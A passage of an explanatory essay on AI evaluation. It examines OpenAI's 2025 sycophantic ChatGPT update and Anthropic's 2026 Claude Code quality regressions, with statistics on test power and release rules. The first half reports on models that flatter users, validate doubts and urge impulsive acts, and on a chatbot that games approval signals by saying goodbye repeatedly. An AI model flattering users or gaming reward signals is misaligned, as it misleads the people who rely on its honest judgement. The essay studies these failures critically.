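Users had started complaining immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also reported more serious behaviour, such as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

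The March version that OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. An A/B test comparing the April update with that version could show only which of two flattering models users preferred.

### No test for flattery

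OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

An evaluator can easily build a basic test by asking a model for feedback on a poem, then asking again in a new conversation and adding "I really like this poem". The feedback should stay the same because the poem is the same. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, using poems, arguments and mathematical work. In 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, a model judge found the feedback more positive when the user had said they liked the work.

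People can also recognise flattery when asked about it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. Even if the difference were half that large, a test with 13 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI might therefore have learned more by asking a few dozen testers about flattery than by asking thousands of users whether they liked the model.

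That comparison used chatbots designed to differ, and people find it harder to notice flattery directed at themselves. In experiments described below, participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A rater with no stake in the poem may better judge whether the praise is deserved.

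### Training on approval

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a combination of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes in the April update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the tenant from earlier sections drafts a furious letter to the landlord and asks for an opinion. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks count for 20% of the reward, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.66. Raising their share to 30% is enough to put the flattering answer ahead, 0.69 to 0.68, so training then encourages flattery.

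OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta reported a similar experiment in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They used the hearts that people can attach to answers from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, but users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. The team trained a model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been trained on these predictions, the predicted and actual rates of hearts had a correlation of 0.95.

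They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on the predicted hearts and compared them in an A/B test:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. The helpfulness scores are only approximate because they came from a model trained on experts' preferences, but the repeated goodbyes are clearly a fault.

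Hearts and helpfulness had generally risen together, so hearts were a reasonable sign of quality until the training rewarded ways of getting them that had little to do with helping the user. Translation systems trained on automatic metrics had the same problem when those metrics ranked them higher than human raters did.

OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the April update and to judge it in the A/B test. A rise in approval therefore partly showed that the training had worked as intended, and was weaker evidence of quality than a rise in a measure OpenAI hadn't trained on.

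### Why a larger trial would not have helped

A larger A/B test would not necessarily have revealed the problem, although OpenAI called its own test small. Meta's test used at least a million prompts for each version, and the 95% interval for the 28% rise in hearts ran from about 19% to 37%. That interval is probably a little too narrow, as with repeated votes on Chatbot Arena. Four million prompts per version would have narrowed it to about 23% to 33%, but would not have shown whether the answers were any more useful.

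Suppose an update gives slightly worse advice, which lowers approval by 2 percentage points, but its flattery raises approval by 5. Approval rises from 70% to 73%. With 10,000 ratings of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1.7 to 4.3 points. With a million ratings of each, it runs from about 2.9 to 3.1. The larger trial measures approval more precisely, but the advice is still worse, so the extra ratings only make the company more confident about releasing an update it should reject.

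The April update also changed several things at once, so an A/B test of the whole update couldn't show whether users liked the flattery, the improved memory or something else.

Having more users helps to find faults if somebody records more than their approval. After the full release, users described the fault and posted examples, which an average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not have provided.

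A longer trial might not have been enough to reveal the flattery either, because satisfaction with a flattering model may not decline over time. In its first statement OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in which participants consistently rated conversations with a sycophantic AI as more helpful than those with a neutral one. Their feeling that the AI understood them grew over the three weeks.

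### Do people rate flattery higher?

People usually rate flattering responses higher, although more flattery doesn't always bring higher ratings. The largest difference is between a model that affirms the user and one that criticises. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants read or discussed an AI's response to a personal conflict. They rated responses that took the user's side as 9% to 15% higher in quality than responses that disapproved, and were 13% more willing to use the same adviser again.

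In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to talk to three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

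Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to be more sycophantic. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. But participants gave the accuracy-first version an average satisfaction rating of 3.8 out of 5, and the ordinary one 4.4. The instructions may also have changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

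The two sycophantic versions didn't get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, even found that participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less enjoyable and 0.07 points less useful than an ordinary one. Ordinary models may already flatter people about as much as people like.

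Evidence from ordinary use suggests the opposite. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations in which an AI might have weakened users' control over their own beliefs or decisions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so the difference could partly reflect the subjects users discussed. Still, these ratings are the same kind of feedback that OpenAI added to its training.

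### What flattery does to people's judgement

Higher ratings would matter less if flattery were harmless. In two of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues used conflicts from a Reddit forum where other users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and read an AI's response. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight turns. The table gives the difference between people who got a sycophantic response and those who got a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7:

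| Conflict | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, with varied source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Telling participants that the response came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgement. A friendly tone didn't significantly change the effect either.

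The experiments compared sycophantic responses with disapproving ones, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. When participants discussed their own conflicts, nobody knew who was in the right, so becoming more confident wasn't necessarily a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues instead compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, with 1,099 people. One sycophantic conversation didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In their three-week experiment, people using the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those using the neutral AI.

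*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported the effects in its title from three experiments on politics with 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, and the shifts came from models that had been made either more or less sycophantic.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence that a somewhat sycophantic adviser can still be useful. It used 30 decision problems, such as dividing money between investments. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made a decision with or without talking to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the final gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by about 0.22 standard deviations, from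 1.03 without a chatbot. It also improved accuracy on problems with a correct answer.

The more sycophantic chatbot reduced the gap by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Extra flattery therefore removed most of the benefit of getting advice, but didn't leave people more extreme than if they had decided alone. These problems are less emotional than a quarrel with a friend, which may be why the results look milder than those of Cheng and colleagues.

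The effect also seems to depend on the task. When Naveed and Fain had 198 people revise emails with feedback from the same four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly. The emails may have been too short for bad feedback to do much harm.

### How much weight to give an impression

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over vibe checks. That is clearly right in hindsight, but OpenAI had to decide before it knew which evidence was wrong, and it had no agreed rule for how much weight to give a tester's doubts.

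Expert impressions can also be wrong. Lambert notes that models often feel strange during development and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. When Conlon and Schwardmann described their experiment to 249 researchers, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart, but it did the opposite. This is only indirect evidence about vibe checks, because the researchers were predicting an experiment's result, not testing a model.

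Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and that testers raise doubts about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. They will flag 4 faulty updates and 19 good ones, so about five in six warnings will be false alarms. Cancelling every flagged update would throw away many good ones, while ignoring the warnings would let all the faulty ones through. It would be sensible to delay a flagged update until somebody has turned the doubt into a specific test. For the April update, that test could have been as simple as the one with the poem.

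User complaints need similar care. They exposed the model's flattery within two days, after OpenAI's own tests had missed it. But when OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Following the loudest complaints would have led OpenAI to remove the flattery in April and restore it in August.

### What OpenAI changed

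After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (making things up) as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is good evidence that the company adopted the sycophancy tests. It reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample of answers, instead of only asking whether users liked them. It was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

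However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. GPT-5 may have become less sycophantic, or may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring method detects. The system card doesn't say whether the final evaluation used a different method. The results from real conversations are stronger evidence than those from fixed prompts, but they also depend on what the grader counts as sycophancy.

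Independent tests by Conlon and Schwardmann were less encouraging. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024. The tests measured one-sided advice across the industry, not sycophancy as OpenAI defines it, so OpenAI may still have reduced the more obvious flattery.

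OpenAI has also published tests of later updates to existing models, a kind of release it had barely explained in April 2025. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluations for that update. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* includes mental health tests and, for the first time, tests of how the model behaves with teenagers.

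It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches on qualitative grounds. No example seems to be public, but a company has little reason to announce a model it held back. The commercial pressure that favoured the April update continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the A/B test had been more likely to return daily to the updated version. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

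## Claude Code in spring 2026: a loss of quality that release tests missed

OpenAI released its flattering update without an agreed rule for weighing good test results against testers' doubts. Even when its tests measure the right thing, a company has to decide what score is good enough for a release. In spring 2026 Anthropic released three changes that made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse for several weeks. Two of them had passed its tests with no sign of a problem.

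### From a score to a release decision

Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish atomic tests, which run the system once and pass or fail on that result, from aggregated tests, which run it several times and apply a rule to all the results. As an example, they asked DroidAgent, an AI agent that operates Android apps, to create a set of flashcards called "Computer Science". In ten attempts with each model, it succeeded nine times using GPT-4o and once using the older GPT-3.5. An atomic test would therefore reject the good version about one time in ten and accept the bad version about as often.

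Under a strict rule, an aggregated test fails if any run fails. This suits safety requirements, or a file format that other software depends on. A threshold rule tolerates some failures, and a distributional rule is based on how much the results vary or how bad the worst ones are. Of the six testing tools that Dobslaw and colleagues reviewed, only Phoenix even averages repeated runs, so developers who want an acceptance rule have to write their own.

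Suppose a team runs a task 20 times and accepts the system if at least 18 runs succeed. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of acceptance is

p²⁰ + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + 190p¹⁸(1 − p)².

The three terms are the probabilities of no failures, one failure and two failures. The table compares this rule with one that requires 90 successes in 100 runs:

| True success rate | Accepted with 18 of 20 | Accepted with 90 of 100 |
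|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 99% |
| 90% | 68% | 58% |
| 80% | 21% | 0.6% |

With 20 runs, a system that succeeds 95% of the time fails the test about 8% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time passes about 21% of the time. Requiring 19 successes would pass the weaker system only 7% of the time, but would reject the better one 26% of the time. Only more runs can reduce both errors. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) adds a third decision, so a release can be promoted, rolled back or held. Holding it makes sense when the evidence is too weak for either of the other two.

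Teams can also combine rules. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends running every test case three to five times and counting it as passed only if all the runs succeed. All the safety cases have to pass, but for ordinary quality cases a share such as 95% is enough. Even the safety requirement can miss rare faults. With 50 safety cases run five times each, a system that breaks a safety rule once in 1,000 runs would still pass 78% of the time.

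Requiring every run to succeed is a demanding standard for ordinary quality. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one programming agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 0.5% in all five. The actual figure was much higher because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time.

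A company updating a product usually also wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. *AgentAssay* (2026) tests whether the success rate has fallen by more than chance would explain, and has the team decide in advance how large a fall would matter. Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Code had a similar purpose.

### Three changes in six weeks

Claude Code lets a Claude model read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. The quality of its work depends on the model and on the software around it, which includes standing instructions called the system prompt. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints to three changes in that software. The changes did not affect developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

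| Change | In effect | What the tests showed | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | Complaints from users |
| Earlier reasoning deleted after a break | 26 March to 10 April | No fault | Complaints, then more than a week of investigation |
| Limit on the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | No loss in several weeks of evaluations | Broader evaluations during the investigation |

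The first change lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the tests found the loss and Anthropic accepted it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* therefore wrongly includes this change among the problems that internal evaluations failed to catch.

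Anthropic misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed. An average may have made the loss look less important than it was. If a tenth of tasks are hard, and lower effort reduces success on those from 60% to 40%, the overall score falls by only 2 points. Programmers who mostly do hard tasks would notice a much larger fall. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible so that users could change it back, but most kept the default. It restored high effort on 7 April.

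The second change contained a programming error. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead it deleted that reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lacked any record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic believes the error also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the software had to reprocess text it would normally have stored.

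Reviews by people and by AI, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the error. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was running only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the error in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the error when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

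The third change was an instruction to keep messages between tool uses to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. After the instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, Anthropic released it with the new model. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed it in the next release.

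### How many questions a 3-point fall requires

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Evaluators often aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If the old and new versions answer separate sets of questions, the number of questions needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

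Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the evaluation, its starting score or whether "3%" meant percentage points. If the score started at 80% and fell by 3 percentage points, to 77%, a reliable test would need about 2,900 questions for each version. If it fell by 3% of 80%, or 2.4 points, the test would need about 4,500.

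A team that only wants to detect falls can use a one-sided test. *AgentAssay* uses a one-sided formula, which gives about 2,300 as the number of questions needed to detect a fall from 80% to 77%.

A paired comparison needs fewer, because both versions answer the same questions. If d is the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)².

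Suppose that on 8% of questions only the old version is right, and on 5% only the new one is. The versions then differ on 13% of questions, and the test needs about 1,100 questions to detect the 3-point drop. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a figure of 969 for a 3-point difference under other assumptions, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions.

Many tests of programming agents are much smaller, because each task takes a long time to write and run. With the same 13% disagreement, a paired test would detect the 3-point fall this often:

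| Tasks | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|
| 200 | 22% |
| 500 | 46% |
| 1,100 | about 80% |

With 200 tasks, a team would usually see no significant fall even though the new version was worse. A report of "no regressions" is therefore reassuring only if the team also states how small a regression the test could have detected.

A disagreement of 13% is also realistic for agents, since *WatchPoint* found 11.5% between two equivalent runs. Most of the disagreement between two versions may therefore be random variation, which a team can reduce by running every task several times. In a worked example with 198 questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* shows that sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

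Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, and says that more mature agents may need larger and harder tests. Starting small makes sense early in development, when a single change often has a large effect. But with 50 separate tasks for each version and a starting score of 80%, the score must fall by about 25 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

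It also recommends a regression suite, a set of tasks that the agent should pass almost every time. Scores near 100% vary less by chance, so an unpaired test needs only about 420 tasks per version to detect a fall from 99% to 96%. But this extra precision doesn't help if a model gets worse at hard tasks while still passing the easy ones.

### Was the 3% drop real?

Differences in how tests are run can change scores even when the test set is large. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers gave the same model the same programming tasks under six memory and processing settings, from strict limits to none. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. They concluded that leaderboard gaps below 3 points "deserve skepticism" unless the set-ups are known to match.

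By that standard, a 3% drop in one evaluation is not overwhelming evidence. Anthropic presumably used matching set-ups to test the prompt, but it published no confidence interval. It had also run several evaluations, which made a chance drop in one of them more likely. But the drop appeared with two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Removing the instruction was still sensible, because shorter messages were a small benefit and Anthropic could restore the old prompt quickly. A company needs stronger evidence to cancel a new model than to reverse a minor change.

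### Situations the test set leaves out

A test set cannot reveal a fault that occurs only in situations it omits, however many tasks it contains. If 10,000 test tasks all start in a new session and finish within an hour, none of them will trigger an error that occurs only after an hour's break. The confidence interval will be narrow, but it will apply only to uninterrupted sessions.

Some users work mostly in these resumed sessions, which Anthropic called a "corner case". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) reports having 11 sessions open that had been left for an hour or more, and estimates spending more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. Anthropic could have learned how common this was from records of how people used the product.

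There was a clear test oracle, so an ordinary assertion would have caught this fault, without human judges or statistics, if somebody had thought of the right situation. A test could simulate a break of an hour, then send two messages and check that the reasoning from the first was still there for the second. Checking only the first message after the break would have missed the error, since deleting old reasoning at that point was intended.

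Scores based only on finished work can also miss faults that the agent works around. If Claude loses its earlier reasoning for an edit, rereads everything and eventually fixes the bug, the task still passes, but the user has waited longer and used more of a paid allowance. Anthropic's guide recommends recording the number of turns, the amount of text processed and the time taken with the result. In resumed sessions, the extra processing might have been easier to notice than a small fall in the success rate.

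### The faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that run the company's models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally made models put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or write obvious errors in code. The third, in software that translates programs for Google's AI chips, sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options.

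Anthropic wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also said it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations". Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

The misrouted requests show how an average can hide a serious fault. When the misrouting began on 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request misrouted. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server.

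Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the answers were. Suppose misrouted requests succeeded 40% of the time instead of 80%. If 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall success rate would fall by about 0.3 points, and an unpaired test would need about 250,000 questions both before and after to detect this reliably. If 16% were affected, it would need about 700. But if Anthropic had tested the two types of server separately with these requests, a few dozen questions on each would probably have revealed a 40-point difference.

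Testing the parts separately is therefore much more efficient than enlarging one overall test, as long as engineers know which parts to separate. Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code itself, so evaluations that sent questions directly to the models would have missed them.

### Telling a real decline from ordinary complaints

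In both years Anthropic said the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A programmer who gives Claude Code 20 tasks a day would see about 4 failures at an 80% success rate and 4.6 at 77%, a difference nobody could reliably notice from one day to the next. In 2026 the complaints also described different symptoms, because the three changes affected different users at different times.

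Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, looked for measurable changes in 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses, according to InfoQ. She found that Claude had begun editing code sooner, after reading less of it, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that a February update which hid the model's reasoning from users had changed only the display. Logs are better evidence that behaviour has changed than of why it changed. Anthropic's later account supports Laurenzo's finding that something had changed, but not every explanation in her audit.

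Other published evidence was weaker. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures hardly differ, and they compare different models rather than Claude Code before and after the changes. Nolan also reports that another security company, TrustedSec, measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. This drop is too large to dismiss as noise if the measurement was sound, but the article doesn't explain how TrustedSec calculated it.

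Complaints can also rise without a large fault. In autumn 2025 OpenAI received more and more reports that its programming agent, Codex, had got worse, although its own use of Codex and its main product statistics showed no immediate sign of a problem. A team spent a week testing possible causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults but no single large one. For example, some older hardware performed slightly worse, and an error that made Codex switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also started connecting more tools to Codex, and more sessions were long enough for it to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowered performance.

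A company has to decide how large a rise in complaints to investigate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, in which faster alarms come with more false ones. Suppose a product gets an average of 100 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 10. An alarm set at 130 would go off by chance about once every two years. If a fault raised the average to 110, the alarm would take about 44 days on average to go off.

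CUSUM, a method E. S. Page published in 1954, detects small, lasting changes sooner. Every day it adds the number of complaints above 105 to a running total, or subtracts the number below 105, without letting the total fall below zero. An alarm set at a total of 50 would detect the same rise in about 10 days, with a false alarm about once every two and a half years. Lowering the limit to 40 would detect the rise about two days sooner but produce a false alarm about every 11 months.

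Actual complaints don't vary this neatly. They increase when a product gains users or when a complaint spreads on social media, so a company should at least count them relative to the number of sessions. It can also record more about each complaint, as OpenAI did when it improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. A cluster of complaints from one type of server is much more informative than the same number with no details.

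Outsiders can monitor models too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 connections to language models every hour for more than four months. Each check asked for a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, mostly in open-weight models. The method costs about 14 cents a year for each model. It can detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has got worse. It also wouldn't have detected the Claude Code faults of 2026, because the models themselves hadn't changed.

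In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar propose a test of whether a new prompt changes a model's answers. Evaluators collect several answers with the old and new prompts and compare how similar the answers are within and between the two groups. They then shuffle the answers between the groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large. The test might well find a difference if applied to Anthropic's length limit, but only because the instruction was meant to shorten the answers. Someone would still have to judge whether the shorter answers were worse.

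### What the remedies can catch

After the April incident, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Anthropic would then be more likely to detect a loss of quality like the one from the length limit, but it would also get more false alarms. With 20 independent evaluations, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless change would have a 64% chance of causing at least one false alarm. Anthropic could rerun any evaluation that showed a drop before deciding whether to reject the change.

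Anthropic also promised to keep testing the effect of each line of the prompt by removing it. Removing lines one at a time can miss problems caused by combinations, and Anthropic said the length limit had hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing each line of a ten-line prompt takes ten tests, but removing each pair takes 45, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

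Anthropic will use gradual rollouts and soak periods for changes that might reduce the quality of Claude's work. In a soak period, a change runs for some time before wider release. These measures can reveal faults in situations that nobody thought to test. A few days of normal use, for example, would include many sessions resumed after an hour. A gradual rollout also limits how many users a fault affects. If the company chooses the users at random, the rollout works as an A/B test. With 100,000 sessions in each group and a success rate of about 80%, it could reliably detect a difference of about half a percentage point.

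Success is hard to measure in real sessions because they don't come with a test that shows whether the work was right. Ratings can stand in for a test, but they misled OpenAI about GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex team looked at whether users were still active from hour to hour, and the results gave some support to its finding about older hardware. This is only an indirect sign of quality, because people can also stop when they have finished their work. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025, but this didn't prevent the faults that summer. A gradual rollout helps only if the company measures something that the fault affects.

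Anthropic will also have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public. OpenAI did this with Codex in October 2025, when it moved all internal use to the customers' setup and removed more than 60 feature flags. Using the public version should prevent internal experiments from hiding a fault. But employees may use the product differently from customers and, like customers, can easily attribute a bad session to chance.

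Anthropic changed its code review to catch errors like the one that deleted Claude's reasoning, which involved several parts of its software. The AI models that review code now have access to more of the related code, but they also have more to review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Claude wrote roughly 90% of the team's code, and that nobody on the team had a complete understanding of how it fitted together. A reviewer can notice a mistake in a situation that no test covers, but is less likely to without knowing how the parts interact.
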